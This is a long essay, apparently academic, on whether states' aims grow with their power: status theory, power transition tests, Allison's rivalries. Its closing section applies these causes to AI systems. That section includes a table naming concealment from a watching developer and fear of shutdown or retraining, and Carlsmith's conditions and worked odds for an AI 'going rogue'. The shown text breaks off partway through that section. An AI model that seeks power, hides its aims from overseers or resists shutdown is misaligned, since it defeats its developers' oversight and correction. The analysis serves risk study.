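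Johnston later argued in *China in a World of Orders* (2019) that asking whether China accepts "the" international order is a mistake, because there are several. China strongly supports rules that protect state sovereignty and has benefited from open trade, but it resists rules that promote political rights. This looks more like selective reform than revolution in the typology of Cooley and his colleagues.

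Ryan Hass, a former American official, thinks China's aims have become clearer. In an essay for China Leadership Monitor, he writes that China wants to change some parts of the international order while keeping the parts that benefit it. Sinica's *Strategic Stalemate* (2026), an interview with Hass, summarizes this vision as an order without its liberal core, rebuilt around sovereign equality. Hass says he once looked for a secret plan in the leaders' compound in Beijing and concluded there was none, because the government states its aims openly.

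China's aim of helping to create a new international political and economic order is also older than it appears. Deng stated it in the same 1990 speech in which he refused to lead the developing world. China can now do more to pursue this aim, but Hass finds that it has been strangely unwilling to pay. Its foreign aid is flat and its lending for infrastructure abroad has shrunk. One would expect a state with new aims to spend a growing share of its resources on influence, not a constant or falling one.

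Tsang (2026) argues in *What the West fails to grasp about China’s strategy* that Xi has much larger ambitions. In his view, Xi wants to forge what he calls a common destiny for humankind by winning over developing countries and taking Taiwan. Roy thinks China wants a veto over its neighbours' policies, which it could obtain through military and economic pressure without conquering anyone. China could have this aim even if, as Kang and his colleagues find, it does not want to invade most of its neighbours.

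Growth has given China interests that Mao's government did not have. It is the world's largest importer of crude oil, and its companies and workers are spread across unstable countries. In 2011 it evacuated about 35,000 citizens from Libya, and in 2017 it opened its first overseas military base, in Djibouti. The minister of state security has since ordered officials to build a system to protect the country's interests abroad. Such a system will probably require more intelligence and military forces outside Asia. China could be drawn into expanding to protect the interests it already has, as Japan was when it moved from Korea into Manchuria. So far China has protected most of its overseas interests with very few troops, and the only overseas base it acknowledges as its own is the one in Djibouti.

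## Status and recognition as motives

Yong Deng, a political scientist who studies China's rise, thinks the country's "overriding foreign policy objective" is international status. If rising states in general want status, other governments have some influence over how much rising states come to want, because those governments decide how much recognition to give them.

### A rank that others must grant

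Greve and Levy (2017), in *Power Transitions, Status Dissatisfaction, and War*, define status as "collective beliefs about a given state's ranking on valued attributes". Status can mean membership of a club, such as the great powers, or rank within one. A government can build a fleet on its own, but its country is a great power in this sense only if others treat it as one.

Status dissatisfaction is the gap between the rank a state's leaders think it deserves and the rank others give it. Rising states are prone to it because, as Gilpin argued, their rank lags behind their power. Greve and Levy also suggest, but do not test, that leaders may come to see the rank they expect as already theirs. They would then feel its absence as a loss, and people tend to take bigger risks to avoid losses than to make gains.

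Suppose a state rises from tenth to fourth in power and its leaders think it now deserves fourth place. A theory based only on power predicts the same aims whether other states treat it as fourth or still treat it as tenth, while status theory predicts different aims in the two cases.

| What other states do | Expectation from power alone | Expectation from status |
|---|---|---|
| Grant the higher rank as the state rises | Wider aims | Aims stop growing or narrow |
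| Withhold the higher rank as the state rises | Wider aims | Wider aims, especially for marks of rank |
| Lower the state's rank while its power stays the same | No change | Wider aims |

Status can also explain why states want particular things. In the late nineteenth century, Western governments treated colonies as a sign of full sovereign standing, so a state could want one for the rank it brought even if the land was worthless. The colony would be a new aim, but it might serve a long-held wish for rank.

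### Japan's war with China, 1894–95

After American warships forced Japan to open its ports in the 1850s, Western governments imposed "unequal treaties" that exempted their citizens from Japanese law. Greve and Levy examine whether Japanese resentment of these treaties helped cause the First Sino-Japanese War. They trace Japan's decision to go to war through historians' accounts and leaders' statements, giving more weight to recurring and private statements.

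The paper gives many examples of Japan's concern with rank. In 1872 the statesman Itō Hirobumi told an audience in Sacramento that Japan would work to stand "on an equal basis" with the countries it was learning from. In the 1880s two officers of the general staff dismissed defence as a goal for "second-rank nations". According to one historian the paper cites, the Japanese saw the treaties more as a source of shame than of danger.

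Greve and Levy conclude that status mattered as much as strategic and economic interests, and that without the status motive Japan would certainly not have gone to war in the 1890s. "Certainly" is too strong for a single case with several plausible causes. Dale Copeland, for example, argues that Japanese leaders feared losing Korean food and markets. Japanese leaders also wanted equal rank partly because they had seen Western powers take territory from China, so a demand for equal rank can express both pride and fear. Greve and Levy also point out that people voice dissatisfaction more readily than satisfaction, which makes dissatisfaction easier to find in documents.

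In this account, power played a large role in when Japan went to war. Japan's two main factions both wanted higher standing, but disagreed about whether to seek it by diplomacy or by force. Yamagata Aritomo opposed war in 1873 because the army was not ready, called it premature in 1884, and supported it in 1894. The advocates of diplomacy came to support war as their efforts failed and victory began to look likely. On this evidence, Japan had wanted equality for decades, and its growing power made that aim feasible to pursue.

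Japan's 1894 treaty with Britain is some evidence against the idea that recognition quickly narrows a state's aims. On 16 July Britain agreed to give up its citizens' exemption from Japanese law, a form of recognition Japan had sought for twenty years. A week later, Japanese troops seized the Korean king and his capital. Status theorists can answer that the exemption would not end until 1899, that only one power had agreed to end it, and that Japan also wanted to displace China at the top of East Asia's hierarchy.

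### Renshon's statistics

Jonathan Renshon's *Fighting for Status* (2017) looks for a general pattern in data that begin in 1817. Renshon infers a state's status from the diplomats it receives, using PageRank, the method Google developed to rank websites, so that a diplomat from a high-status state counts for more than one from a low-status state. A second algorithm sorts states into groups of peers. Renshon then measures a state's status deficit by comparing its rank in material power with its status rank in its group.

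Renshon (2016), in *Status Deficits and War*, reports that states with status deficits are more likely to start wars and militarized disputes, which include threats and displays of force. Starting a conflict and winning one both raise a state's status over the next five and ten years. In a review of the book, Joslyn Barnhart notes that starting a conflict, whatever the outcome, raised status almost as much as winning one (Levy, Barnhart and colleagues, 2019, *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 23*). If so, states may fight for status because fighting raises it, and not only because they are angry.

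Robert Trager, another reviewer, raises a serious problem with the measure. If a state climbs from tenth to fifth in power and its diplomatic ties stay the same, its status deficit grows by five places. Any tendency of rising states to start conflicts will then look like an effect of status. Separating the effects of power and status would require cases where power stayed level while recognition fell, or where recognition kept pace with growing power.

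Some of the rankings are also odd. For 1817 the method puts Bavaria first in the world and Britain fifth, though Britain had just led the coalition that defeated Napoleon. It puts Prussia fifth among the German states and leaves out Prussia's competition with the great powers. Renshon accepts that assigning each state to one group is a significant limitation, because it misses states that are trying to enter a higher group.

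Findings may depend on how status is measured. Yu's *Remeasuring Status* treats status as having several distinct but correlated dimensions, and finds that the mismatch between states' attributes and the recognition they received generally shrank over five decades.

Trager also points out that Renshon finds no effect of status deficits before the First World War, though he finds one in each later period. Historians usually think governments cared most about status in the earlier period, which includes most of the well-known cases of status-seeking, such as Japan in 1894 and the German fleet. The link between deficits and conflict is also weaker for major powers than for small states, so Renshon's statistics are weakest for the states that matter most here.

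### An experiment with officials and officers

*Losing Face and Sinking Costs* (Renshon 2015) tested whether a threat to status changes how people make decisions. The participants were 77 senior officials and military officers on a course at Harvard and 64 other adults from the Boston area with similar backgrounds. Some wrote about a situation at work in which they might lose status, some about one in which they might gain it, and the rest about an ordinary day.

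They then played a game about fighting for an island. Each player started with half of the island and 100 units of soldiers, worth $10 in total. In each round they could stop and keep their remaining money, or spend up to 15 units trying to take more land. The prize for capturing the whole island was $200. Because Renshon designed the game so that players steadily lost ground, the amount they spent measured how long they persisted in a losing cause.

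People who had written about losing status spent more on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Among them, those with little authority at work spent more than average and those with a lot spent less. This pattern held for several measures of power, including how many people they had managed and how powerful they felt.

If these results carry over to governments, growing power should make leaders less likely to react badly to a threatened loss of rank, which is nearly the opposite of the worry about rising states. However, the experiment tested the fear of losing a rank, while a rising state more often resents being refused one. It also measured how persistently people pursued a fixed aim, not whether they came to want more. Renshon notes that even leaders of strong states can feel weak, for example when they think their country is in decline.

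### Humiliation and the scramble for Africa

Barnhart gives emotion a larger role than Renshon does. She argues that states are especially likely to compete for status after a public humiliation, because it provokes anger and other strong feelings. One of her studies uses evidence from the scramble for Africa, the rapid European conquest of the continent in the late nineteenth century.

France fits her argument well. It lost Alsace-Lorraine to Germany in 1871, and ten years later it took control of Tunisia, which had played no part in that defeat. The republican leader Léon Gambetta wrote to the prime minister, Jules Ferry, that France was becoming a great power again. France had fallen behind Germany since 1870, so the theory that states' aims grow with their relative power would not predict this expansion.

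But France also had other reasons to take Tunisia. Italy wanted the territory, French investors had claims there, and Bismarck had encouraged France to take it, which made the conquest easier. French opinion was divided over whether colonies could restore the country's standing. Nationalists such as Paul Déroulède saw them as a distraction from recovering Alsace-Lorraine, and Ferry fell from power in 1885 after a military setback in Vietnam.

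### The racial equality proposal

A state has a reason to be patient if it expects to gain recognition eventually. Ward (2017) studies rising powers that conclude they will never be accepted, a belief he calls status immobility. As Greve and Levy summarize his argument, this belief can lead to conflict by reducing domestic support for politicians who want to work within the existing order, since they have promised that good conduct will bring acceptance.

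Ward's main example is Japan. At the Paris peace conference in February 1919, Japanese delegates asked that the Covenant of the League of Nations forbid discrimination by race or nationality against citizens of member states. Australia's prime minister, Billy Hughes, fought the proposal because he wanted to keep Asian immigrants out. In April Japan offered a milder sentence for the preamble, endorsing "the equality of nations", and 11 of the 17 votes in the commission drafting the Covenant supported it. Woodrow Wilson, who chaired the commission, ruled that adoption required a unanimous vote.

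The refusal was more galling because Japan had gained so much else. It kept Germany's former rights in Shandong, received a mandate over Pacific islands, and became a permanent member of the League Council. In 1924 the United States passed an immigration law that excluded the Japanese almost completely because of their race, which no gain in territory or rank could change.

The years after 1919 don't fit a simple version of the theory, because Japan accepted naval limits and gave up territory after the other powers had refused it racial equality. Ward's version can explain the delay if Japanese leaders still hoped for acceptance in the 1920s and lost that hope around 1931. That explanation would need evidence of such a change, and the officers who seized Manchuria had wanted its resources and been planning for a future war. Status immobility better explains Japan's departure from the League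 in 1933, after the Assembly had voted 42 to 1 to reject its case over Manchuria. Japan already held the territory, and leaving the League added nothing to its security.

### The German fleet and the language of honour

Michelle Murray's *Identity, Insecurity, and Great Power Politics* (2010) explains Germany's naval expansion as a struggle for recognition. In her account, battleships were the visible mark of a world power, and German leaders wanted Britain to acknowledge that Germany had become one. Britain saw the ships as a threat and built more of its own, so the attempt made recognition less likely. The desire for recognition helps explain why Tirpitz's fleet appealed to people who cared little about his plan for deterring Britain.

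Jack Levy, who introduces the roundtable on Renshon's book, points out that in 1911–12 Germany gave up the naval race, moved money back to the army and reached a temporary détente with Britain. He suggests that Germany may therefore be an example of a great power that was *unwilling* to fight for status. Germany may have wanted status enough to start building the fleet, but not enough to keep funding it once the army seemed to need the money more.

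The two motives are hard to separate because high status is also useful. A state that others respect may get better terms in negotiations and face fewer challenges. Judgments about Russia's motives in July 1914, for example, can depend heavily on how one reads a few sentences. Foreign Minister Sergey Sazonov told his colleagues that if Russia abandoned Serbia, it would "henceforth have to take second place among the Powers". In his report to the tsar the next day, he wrote little about honour and a lot about the balance of power. Renshon thinks Russian leaders were mostly concerned with status, but Levy and William Mulligan think they feared losing influence in the Balkans and their reputation for standing firm.

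Leaders also appeal to honour to win support for policies they have chosen for other reasons. Mutsu Munemitsu, Japan's foreign minister in 1894, wrote in his memoirs that he had only ever seen Korean reform as a political necessity, though the government had presented it as a civilizing mission. Greve and Levy answer that such appeals work only if the public cares about national standing, so even insincere ones are evidence that status matters. Their point about the public is reasonable, but it doesn't show whether the leaders would have acted differently without any concern for status.

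In their review *The Status of Status in World Politics* (2021), Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent criticize the field's usual definition of status for treating different things as one. For example, being admitted to a club may affect a state differently from rising within it. A state outside a club may copy its members to get in, as Japan did by adopting Western law, while a state already inside may compete with them.

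### Whether recognition satisfies: Britain and the United States

Britain's treatment of the United States around 1900 is the best-known case of a leading power granting recognition to a rising one. In 1893 Britain raised its legation in Washington to an embassy, a rank that European governments had mostly kept for dealings between great powers. More important concessions followed:

- In 1896 Britain agreed to arbitrate Venezuela's border with British Guiana, after the United States had claimed the right to insist on it.
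- In 1901 it gave up its treaty right to an equal say over any canal across Central America.
- In 1903 the British judge on the Alaska boundary tribunal sided with the three Americans against the two Canadians.

It also withdrew most of its warships from American waters over the following years.

Venezuela is the most useful of these cases because Britain granted the United States status there while giving up little of material value. Britain accepted that Washington had a say in the dispute, and the arbitrators then awarded Britain most of the land in 1899. The canal and Alaska concessions gave the United States material benefits, so any satisfaction they produced may have had little to do with status.

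American leaders did eventually become friendlier to Britain, although the Senate narrowly rejected a general arbitration treaty with it in May 1897. War between the two countries soon seemed very unlikely, and the United States made no serious attempt to take Canada. Murray's later book, *The Struggle for Recognition in International Relations* (2019), contrasts this outcome with Germany's, and argues that recognition made American power look legitimate, while Germany's power looked threatening because it was denied recognition.

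The direction of causation is uncertain, since Britain had good reasons to treat the two countries differently. Unlike an American fleet across the Atlantic, a German fleet in the North Sea could threaten London. Britain also needed friends during the South African War of 1899–1902, and many British and American politicians believed they belonged to the same "Anglo-Saxon" race. Britain may have recognized the United States because it already seemed less dangerous.

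Recognition also did not narrow American aims in general, though it did change whom the United States saw as an opponent. The annexations of 1898 and the interventions in the Caribbean came after the Venezuelan settlement, and British goodwill made some of them easier.

The effect had limits even towards Britain. In 1916 Congress approved a huge building programme for a navy "second to none". Britain accepted equality in battleships at the Washington Conference of 1921–22, and the United States did not go beyond it. Recognition seems to have satisfied the American demand, although Congress was also unwilling to pay for more ships. In 1927 the two governments quarrelled over cruisers at Geneva and failed to reach an agreement.

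## Measuring revisionism and testing power transition theory

The American economy overtook the British one in the late 1870s, and the two countries did not go to war. Germany caught up with Britain a generation later, and the two went to war in 1914. Power transition theory, which the political scientist A. F. K. Organski set out in *World Politics* (1958), attributes such differences to how satisfied each rising state was with the existing international order. Researchers in this tradition have done much of the statistical work on rising states.

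### Parity and dissatisfaction

Organski pictured international politics as a pyramid with a dominant state at the top. That state shaped the rules when it was strongest and benefits from them more than others do. Some of the great powers below it are satisfied with this arrangement, and some think they get too little. A dissatisfied state will not attack the dominant one without a fair chance of winning, so war is most likely when a dissatisfied challenger reaches parity. Researchers usually set the threshold for parity at 80 percent of the dominant state's power.

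Growth gives the challenger an opportunity and dissatisfaction gives it a motive, but Organski did not claim that growth causes the dissatisfaction. J. Patrick Rhamey, who works in this tradition, insists in *Roundtable XII-2* (DiCicco, Chong and colleagues, 2020) that satisfaction is "not a causal consequence of parity". Kim and Gates (2015) point out in *Power Transition Theory and the Rise of China* that Organski foresaw China's rise in 1958 but was cautious about whether it would lead to war with the United States.

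The theory therefore describes a challenger that already wants a different order and acts once its chances are good. Some scholars think states become more satisfied as they gain power, which is the opposite of the strong claim. Douglas Lemke and William Reed's 1998 article "Power Is Not Satisfaction" drew a reply from John Oneal, Indra de Soysa and Yong-Hee Park called "But Power and Wealth Are Satisfying".

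### The table of 1980

Organski and Jacek Kugler published the best-known test of power transition theory in *The War Ledger* (1980). They measured power by gross national product and examined pairs of leading states over periods of about twenty years.

| Power of the two states | No major war | Major war |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 4 | 0 |
| Roughly equal, neither overtakes the other | 6 | 0 |
| Roughly equal, one overtakes the other | 5 | 5 |

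All five cases of war fell among the ten overtakings. If the cases had been distributed at random among the twenty observations, all five would have fallen among the overtakings only about 1.6 percent of the time. But that calculation assumes the observations are independent, and they are not. Organski and Kugler considered only four wars (the Franco-Prussian War, the Russo-Japanese War and the two world wars), so at least one war accounts for more than one case.

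Half of the overtakings were peaceful. Dissatisfaction is supposed to explain which ones led to war, but the table leaves it out. Jack Levy, another contributor to DiCicco's roundtable, observes that later tests have rarely included it either, perhaps because researchers cannot agree on how to measure it.

Levy also doubts that the wars in the table were the kind the theory describes. The theory is about challenges to the dominant state and its order, but neither France and Prussia in 1870 nor Russia and Japan in 1904 were fighting over Britain's position, and in 1914 German leaders worried mainly about Russia.

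Researchers also disagree about when war is most likely. Organski originally expected the challenger to attack before it overtook the dominant state, but he and Kugler later found that it attacked afterwards. In a 2000 book, Ronald Tammen and other power transition researchers again placed the greatest danger before the overtaking. Levy points out that a challenger has good reason to wait until it is ahead, whereas a declining state has reason to strike before then. If the declining state starts the war, that shows what it feared but may show very little about the rising state's aims.

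Even the date of parity depends on the measure. A widely used index from the Correlates of War project averages each state's share of the world's population, industrial production, energy use and military resources. According to Rhamey, China overtook the United States on this index in the late 1990s, when few people would have considered the two countries equally powerful.

### Four ways to measure dissatisfaction

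The most common measure compares a state's alliances with those of the dominant state, on the assumption that satisfied states choose similar partners. Early studies used a rank correlation. Many later ones use a score that Curtis Signorino and Jeffrey Ritter introduced in 1999. A simple version gives each alliance a number: 3 for a promise to defend, 2 for a promise of neutrality, 1 for a promise to consult and 0 for no alliance. If *a* and *b* are the two states' numbers for the same partner, and there are *n* partners, the score is

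*S* = 1 − 2 × (sum of |*a* − *b*|) / (3*n*).

It runs from 1 for identical alliances to −1 for completely opposite ones. The numbers below are for late 1882 and use four great powers as partners.

| | Austria-Hungary | Italy | Russia | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Germany | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| United States | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Germany's differences from Britain add up to 8 out of a possible 12, so its score is 1 − 16/12, or −0.33. The United States scores 1. These scores would mislead an analyst into concluding that Germany was dissatisfied and the United States fully satisfied. Bismarck was making these alliances to keep the borders of 1871, and the United States would still have scored 1 in 1898, when it took the Philippines from Spain. Full versions of the measure include many more states and may weight them by size, which would change the scores. But because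 Britain avoided alliances, any state that relied on them would still look unlike Britain.

Suzanne Werner and Kugler, and also Lemke and Werner, looked for unusual military build-ups in their 1996 studies. The basic calculation subtracts a normal growth rate from the actual growth rate of military spending. The normal rate may come from the state's own earlier trend, its economic growth or the dominant state's spending. If economic growth is the baseline, a state whose military budget grows by 12 percent in a year while its economy grows by 4 percent has an excess of 8 percentage points.

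By this measure, Germany today would look highly dissatisfied, because its defence budget is growing much faster than its economy. Yet it is arming mainly to defend existing borders against Russia. The measure can also miss a state that is about to expand. Japan spent less on its armed forces in the later 1920s than at the start of the decade, and then a Japanese force of about 10,000 men began conquering Manchuria.

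Researchers can score votes in the United Nations General Assembly much as they score alliances, with 2 for yes, 1 for abstention and 0 for no. Suppose that in ten votes a rising state agrees with the dominant one four times, differs by one point twice and votes the opposite way four times. The differences add up to 10 out of a possible 20, which gives a score of 0. More elaborate methods estimate each state's position from the whole pattern of votes, to separate changes in its position from changes in the agenda.

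These votes began only in 1946, too late for five of the seven cases from the United States to China. They can also mislead about later cases. For much of the 2000s, Japan sponsored annual resolutions on abolishing nuclear weapons that the United States voted against. Judged by those votes, Japan looks like an opponent of the American-led order, although it relied on American nuclear protection and hosted American troops.

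Researchers can also code a sample of leaders' statements as supporting or criticizing the existing order, then subtract the share that supports it from the share that criticizes it. Ideally, two people code the same passages separately to check that they agree. But careful coding cannot correct for a dishonest speaker. If 14 of 20 passages from Hitler's Reichstag speeches of 1933 and 1935 promised peace and 6 attacked the Treaty of Versailles, his score would be 0.3 − 0.7, or −0.4, which would make him a supporter of the existing order. The same objection applies to studies that count phrases in Chinese official sources.

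Rhamey thinks no single measure is enough and recommends combining several, including one of status. Combining measures helps when their errors differ, but alliances and United Nations votes both measure distance from the dominant state. Averaging them would not correct the assumption that disagreeing with that state means disliking the order. In a master's dissertation, *Power transition theory*, Nathan (2022) calls the measurement of satisfaction largely ad hoc. Nathan proposes separating political from economic dissatisfaction, on the hypothesis that political dissatisfaction is more likely to lead to war.

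### Calling a state revisionist because it fought

Without a good measure of dissatisfaction, an analyst may be tempted to infer it from the war it is supposed to explain. The analyst could label the five overtakings in the 1980 table that led to war "dissatisfied" and the five peaceful ones "satisfied". The theory would then fit all ten cases, but it would fit equally well if the other five had led to war, so the fit would not test the theory.

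Researchers can make the same mistake when a state stays at peace, by inferring that it is satisfied. In the roundtable on *Thucydides's Trap?* (2020), Rhamey accuses the book's author, the political scientist Steve Chan, of treating China as satisfied because it has not behaved violently. But China may have refrained from attacking Taiwan because an invasion across the strait would be too difficult. To avoid this circularity, researchers need evidence of a state's aims from before the war or peace they are trying to explain, and preferably coders who do not know which states later fought.

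Levy adds that dissatisfaction differs from revisionism. A small state may hate the existing order and be unable to do anything about it, and a great power may dislike the order but choose a safer course than challenging it. An analyst who uses conduct to measure dissatisfaction will miss such states.

Germany in the 1920s is a good test of power transition theory because it was at peace. According to *Power transition theory and the peculiar case of Weimarian Germany*, Germany regained parity with the dominant power then, and power transition theorists explain the peace by saying Germany was satisfied. That is hard to believe of a country that resented the Treaty of Versailles and refused to accept its eastern border as final. Rauch (2016), in *Adjusting Power Transition Theory*, finds that Germany was not clearly satisfied and that its dissatisfaction rose and fell over the period. He therefore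 wants researchers to measure degrees of satisfaction instead of classifying states as either satisfied or dissatisfied.

Rauch's other correction is that Germany was always weaker than the defenders of the existing order combined, even when it matched the strongest of them. Suppose Germany has a power of 90, Britain 100 and France 70. Germany has 90 percent of Britain's power, well past the usual threshold for parity, but only 53 percent of the two countries' combined power. If German leaders expected to face both, they had good reason to keep the peace however dissatisfied they were. This supports the view that German governments in the 1920s wanted changes they were not yet strong enough to pursue.

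### Whether a rising state wants to lead

A state can dislike the existing order without wanting to replace it. Rauch's *Beyond Peace and War* adds "will to power" as a third variable alongside power and satisfaction. It covers how active a state is abroad, whether it has a particular international order in mind, and what means it is willing to use. Of these, only the wish for a particular order is strictly an aim.

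In a model with three variables, a state can become the strongest without taking over leadership. Rauch calls the transition "eschewed" if the state is satisfied with the order and does not want to lead, and "missed" if it is dissatisfied but lacks the will to act. He thinks either label describes the United States in the nineteenth century better than the usual label of "peaceful transition", because the country kept its distance from European politics long after its economy had become the largest.

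This helps to explain why the United States' ambitions did not grow in step with its wealth. But explaining inaction by a lack of will to power again risks circularity, because an analyst who infers a lack of will from inaction will find it in every state that did not act. Rauch's second element could avoid this problem if historians looked for plans for a new order that were written before the state acted on them. By that test, American planners clearly had such plans in 1940–41, and Woodrow Wilson had them in 1918.

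Rauch also applies his variables to the dominant state. Its leaders may tire of defending the order, which can make a transition peaceful even if the rising state is dissatisfied. They may also come to dislike the order they inherited. *A tale of two power transitions* (Rauch, 2017) applies the three variables to Britain's relations with the United States and Imperial Germany.

According to Steve Chan, power transition theorists take for granted that the dominant state supports the existing order because it created that order, and they tend to assume that rising states oppose it. He argues that the United States has often acted as a revisionist power while dominant, and that China mostly has not. Levy agrees that researchers should settle such questions with evidence and apply the same criteria to every state, though he expects disagreement about China.

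Yuan-kang Wang, another reviewer, accepts that researchers have confused rising power with revisionism, but he objects that Steve Chan does not count territorial expansion as revisionist. Chan's choice excludes the evidence that most people would look at first. Rhamey finds it implausible that China is more satisfied with a liberal order than the United States is. This disagreement is partly about which order each side means, since there are several, as Johnston argues.

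### How often transitions lead to war

Lebow and Valentino (2009), in *Lost in transition*, reject most of the theory. They find that power transitions are very rare, have mostly been peaceful, and seldom result from one economy growing faster than another. Transitions have more often resulted from wars than caused them. A state may overtake its rival by defeating it in war, in which case a correlation between transitions and war would be weak evidence about the effects of rising power.

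They also find that rising and dominant states seldom fight each other, and that when they do, neither side is mainly trying to defend or revise the international order. They add that no state has been dominant enough to run the system for long in its own interest at the other major powers' expense. If so, the kind of order that challengers are supposed to resent has never lasted. In *The Past and Future of War*, Lebow similarly finds from data on wars since 1648 that states fought much more often for standing than for security or material gain.

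These results depend on what counts as a transition. Steve Chan recognizes only one clear case, the United States overtaking Britain. Levy would add France replacing Spain as the dominant power in Europe by 1648, and England replacing the Netherlands as the leading naval and commercial power, which involved several wars. With so few cases, adding or dropping two or three can change whether transitions look mostly peaceful.

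Power transition researchers have responded to the shortage of cases by looking beyond the most powerful states. Lemke studied regional hierarchies, in which a locally dominant state faces local challengers, and so obtained many more cases. DiCicco and Levy (1999), in *Power Shifts and Problem Shifts*, consider this progress, though they are more critical of some other developments in the theory. Rhamey argues that the larger body of research consistently finds war more likely between states of similar power. That may be true even if growing power doesn't change what states want, because evenly matched states can both hope to win.

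### Allison's sixteen rivalries

Graham Allison's *Destined for War* (2017) brought a simpler version of the argument to a wide audience. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* summarizes his sixteen cases from the past five hundred years, twelve of which ended in war. The four peaceful cases include Spain's challenge to Portugal, which the two kingdoms settled by dividing their overseas claims in the 1494 Treaty of Tordesillas.

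Allison's count of twelve wars in sixteen cases depends heavily on how he chose the cases. To qualify, a rising power had to have "threatened to displace" a ruling one. This excludes states that grew quickly without threatening anyone's position, which are the cases most likely to show that rising power does not widen aims. Peaceful rises are also easier to overlook because historians write less about them. Adding nine peaceful cases would bring the share that ended in war below half. The Belfer Center keeps a list of possible additions and invites suggestions, so it does not present the sixteen as final.

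There is also no comparison group. Great powers fought often in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries whether or not one was rising, so a high rate of war among rivals from that period may simply reflect this. Levy also notes William Thompson's objection that the list mixes struggles over one region with struggles over global leadership.

Even a complete list of wars would be little help in judging whether the rising states' aims had grown. In Allison's second case, France was the ruling power and the Habsburgs were rising after Charles of Spain became Holy Roman emperor in 1519. France's King Francis I pushed his allies to invade Habsburg lands because he feared encirclement. That fear is enough to explain the war, whether or not Charles's aims had grown.

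Sweden's case is more relevant to the question. The Belfer Center reports that King Gustavus Adolphus entered the Thirty Years' War in 1630 mainly for security, after Habsburg forces had reached the Baltic coast. After early victories, his "ambition grew along with his power", and he resolved to weaken the emperor so much that he could never threaten Sweden again. This fits Labs's argument that war aims widen with success. But Gustavus may still have wanted only security and chosen a more ambitious way to get it, and a short case summary isn't enough to tell.

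### Tests of power against aims

Recent work has improved on the 1980 test. Levy considers Susan Sample's 2018 article on power, wealth and satisfaction a more promising attempt at measurement than earlier ones. But researchers in such studies use satisfaction to predict conflict and do not usually ask whether it falls as power rises.

Michael Beckley's work suggests that a state's rise may matter less than the end of that rise. According to WordDisk's *Power Transition Theory*, an encyclopedia entry, he argued in 2023 that rising powers have acted aggressively when they realized they would not catch their rivals or achieve their ambitions without drastic action. His examples include American imperialism in the late nineteenth century and the outbreak of the Second World War. Japan's decision to go to war in 1941 fits this pattern well, but the American example is weaker because the United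 States had already overtaken its main economic rivals and continued to pull ahead. A state that acts before its chances disappear may also be pursuing aims it has held for years rather than new ones.

Benjamin Fordham's 2011 article *Who Wants to Be a Major Power?* is closer to a direct test, since its subject is the expansion of foreign policy ambition. In a passage that Rauch quotes, Fordham warns against assuming that power and influence abroad are "intrinsically appealing". If they were, he observes, one would expect potentially powerful states to have mobilized more of their wealth over the last two centuries than they did. This counts against the strong claim but is less informative about the weak one, and mobilization is still a measure of conduct rather than of aims.

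None of these studies directly measures whether leaders come to want more as their state's relative power grows. A direct test would begin with all states above a certain size, including those that never fought. Researchers would record each state's leaders' aims from private papers at fixed intervals, before looking at what the state did next. They could then compare rising states with non-rising states that faced similar threats and had similar governments. If aims widened in 12 of 30 rising states and 9 of 30 non-rising states, the evidence for the weak claim would be the difference of 10 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance with so few cases.

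## Which causes of growing aims could apply to AI systems

States have expanded their aims for several reasons, each of which depends on facts about states that may not hold for an AI system. An AI system's aims are the outcomes its planning selects for, whether or not it has experiences. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI systems can learn complex strategies whether or not they consciously strategize as people do. They also observe that the usual arguments for expecting advanced AI to seek power resemble neorealism, the school Waltz founded.

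| Cause | Example among states | What would have to be true of an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper options | China's operations in the South China Sea | It plans for outcomes that power would serve, and its chance of success rises |
| Insecurity | Germany's fear of Russia in 1914 | Shutdown or retraining would defeat its aims, and neither side can rely on the other's promises |
| Concealment | Hitler's peace speeches | It has an aim its developer would remove, and it can tell when the developer is watching |
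| Drawn-in expansion | Japan's move from Korea into Manchuria | Its task has no clear end, and each thing it acquires needs protecting |
| Status | Japan before 1894 | Its training has led it to pursue rank or recognition |
| Change of ruler | Germany in 1933 | A new or retrained model takes over the old one's access |

### Cheaper options

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists the conditions an AI system must meet before it seeks power in ways its developers did not intend, which he calls "going rogue". The system has to make plans, carry them out consistently and include rogue plans among those it considers. It also has to care about results in the world, over a period long enough to gain power and then use it. A system with ten minutes to finish a coding task may not have time to hack into extra computers, even if they would be useful. Carlsmith expects AI systems to meet most of these conditions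 simply because companies will build them to do long and complicated jobs.

Going rogue must also look better to the system than its best alternative. This depends on its chance of success, how much it values the power, how much it dislikes the steps needed to get it, how bad failure would be and how good the alternative is. Carlsmith's example is an employee who could steal about $10 million by hacking into her company's payment system. She has a 50% chance of getting away with it, but even then she would have to live on the run. She may also dislike lying and stealing, fear prison and be fairly happy in her job.

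Some invented numbers show how these factors combine. Suppose that carrying on as normal is worth 50 to a system, power is worth 100, the steps needed to get it cost 20, and failure is worth −100. If *p* is the chance of success, a rogue attempt is worth

80*p* − 100(1 − *p*).

At a 50 percent chance of success this comes to −10, and at 90 percent to 62. The attempt becomes worthwhile once the chance passes about 83 percent. As in Gilpin's model, the system's preferences never change, but a developer who saw it behave well at 50 percent and go rogue at 90 might think its aims had grown.

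A very capable system may also have more routes to power. If one of them involves nothing it dislikes, the penalty of 20 disappears and the threshold falls to 75 percent. If success is also certain, the system will go ahead if power is worth even slightly more to it than the alternative. Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments for expecting an AI takeover rely heavily on this extreme case, in which one system could easily take over the world by many routes.

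In less extreme cases, developers can influence both a system's aims and what it can do. Carlsmith compares this to how societies reduce crime, by making it hard to get away with and by teaching children that it is wrong. He is less hopeful about avoiding a broader vulnerability, in which people keep their power only because AI systems choose not to seek it or because efforts to restrict those systems succeed.

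### Insecurity

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies a bargaining model that political scientists use to explain why states fight even though war destroys resources they could have shared. Two sides, A and B, divide resources worth 1. If A would win a war with probability *p*, and war would destroy a share *d* of the resources, A can expect *p*(1 − *d*) from fighting and B (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). With even odds and a fifth of the resources destroyed, each side can expect 0.4. Both would therefore prefer any deal that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 to war.

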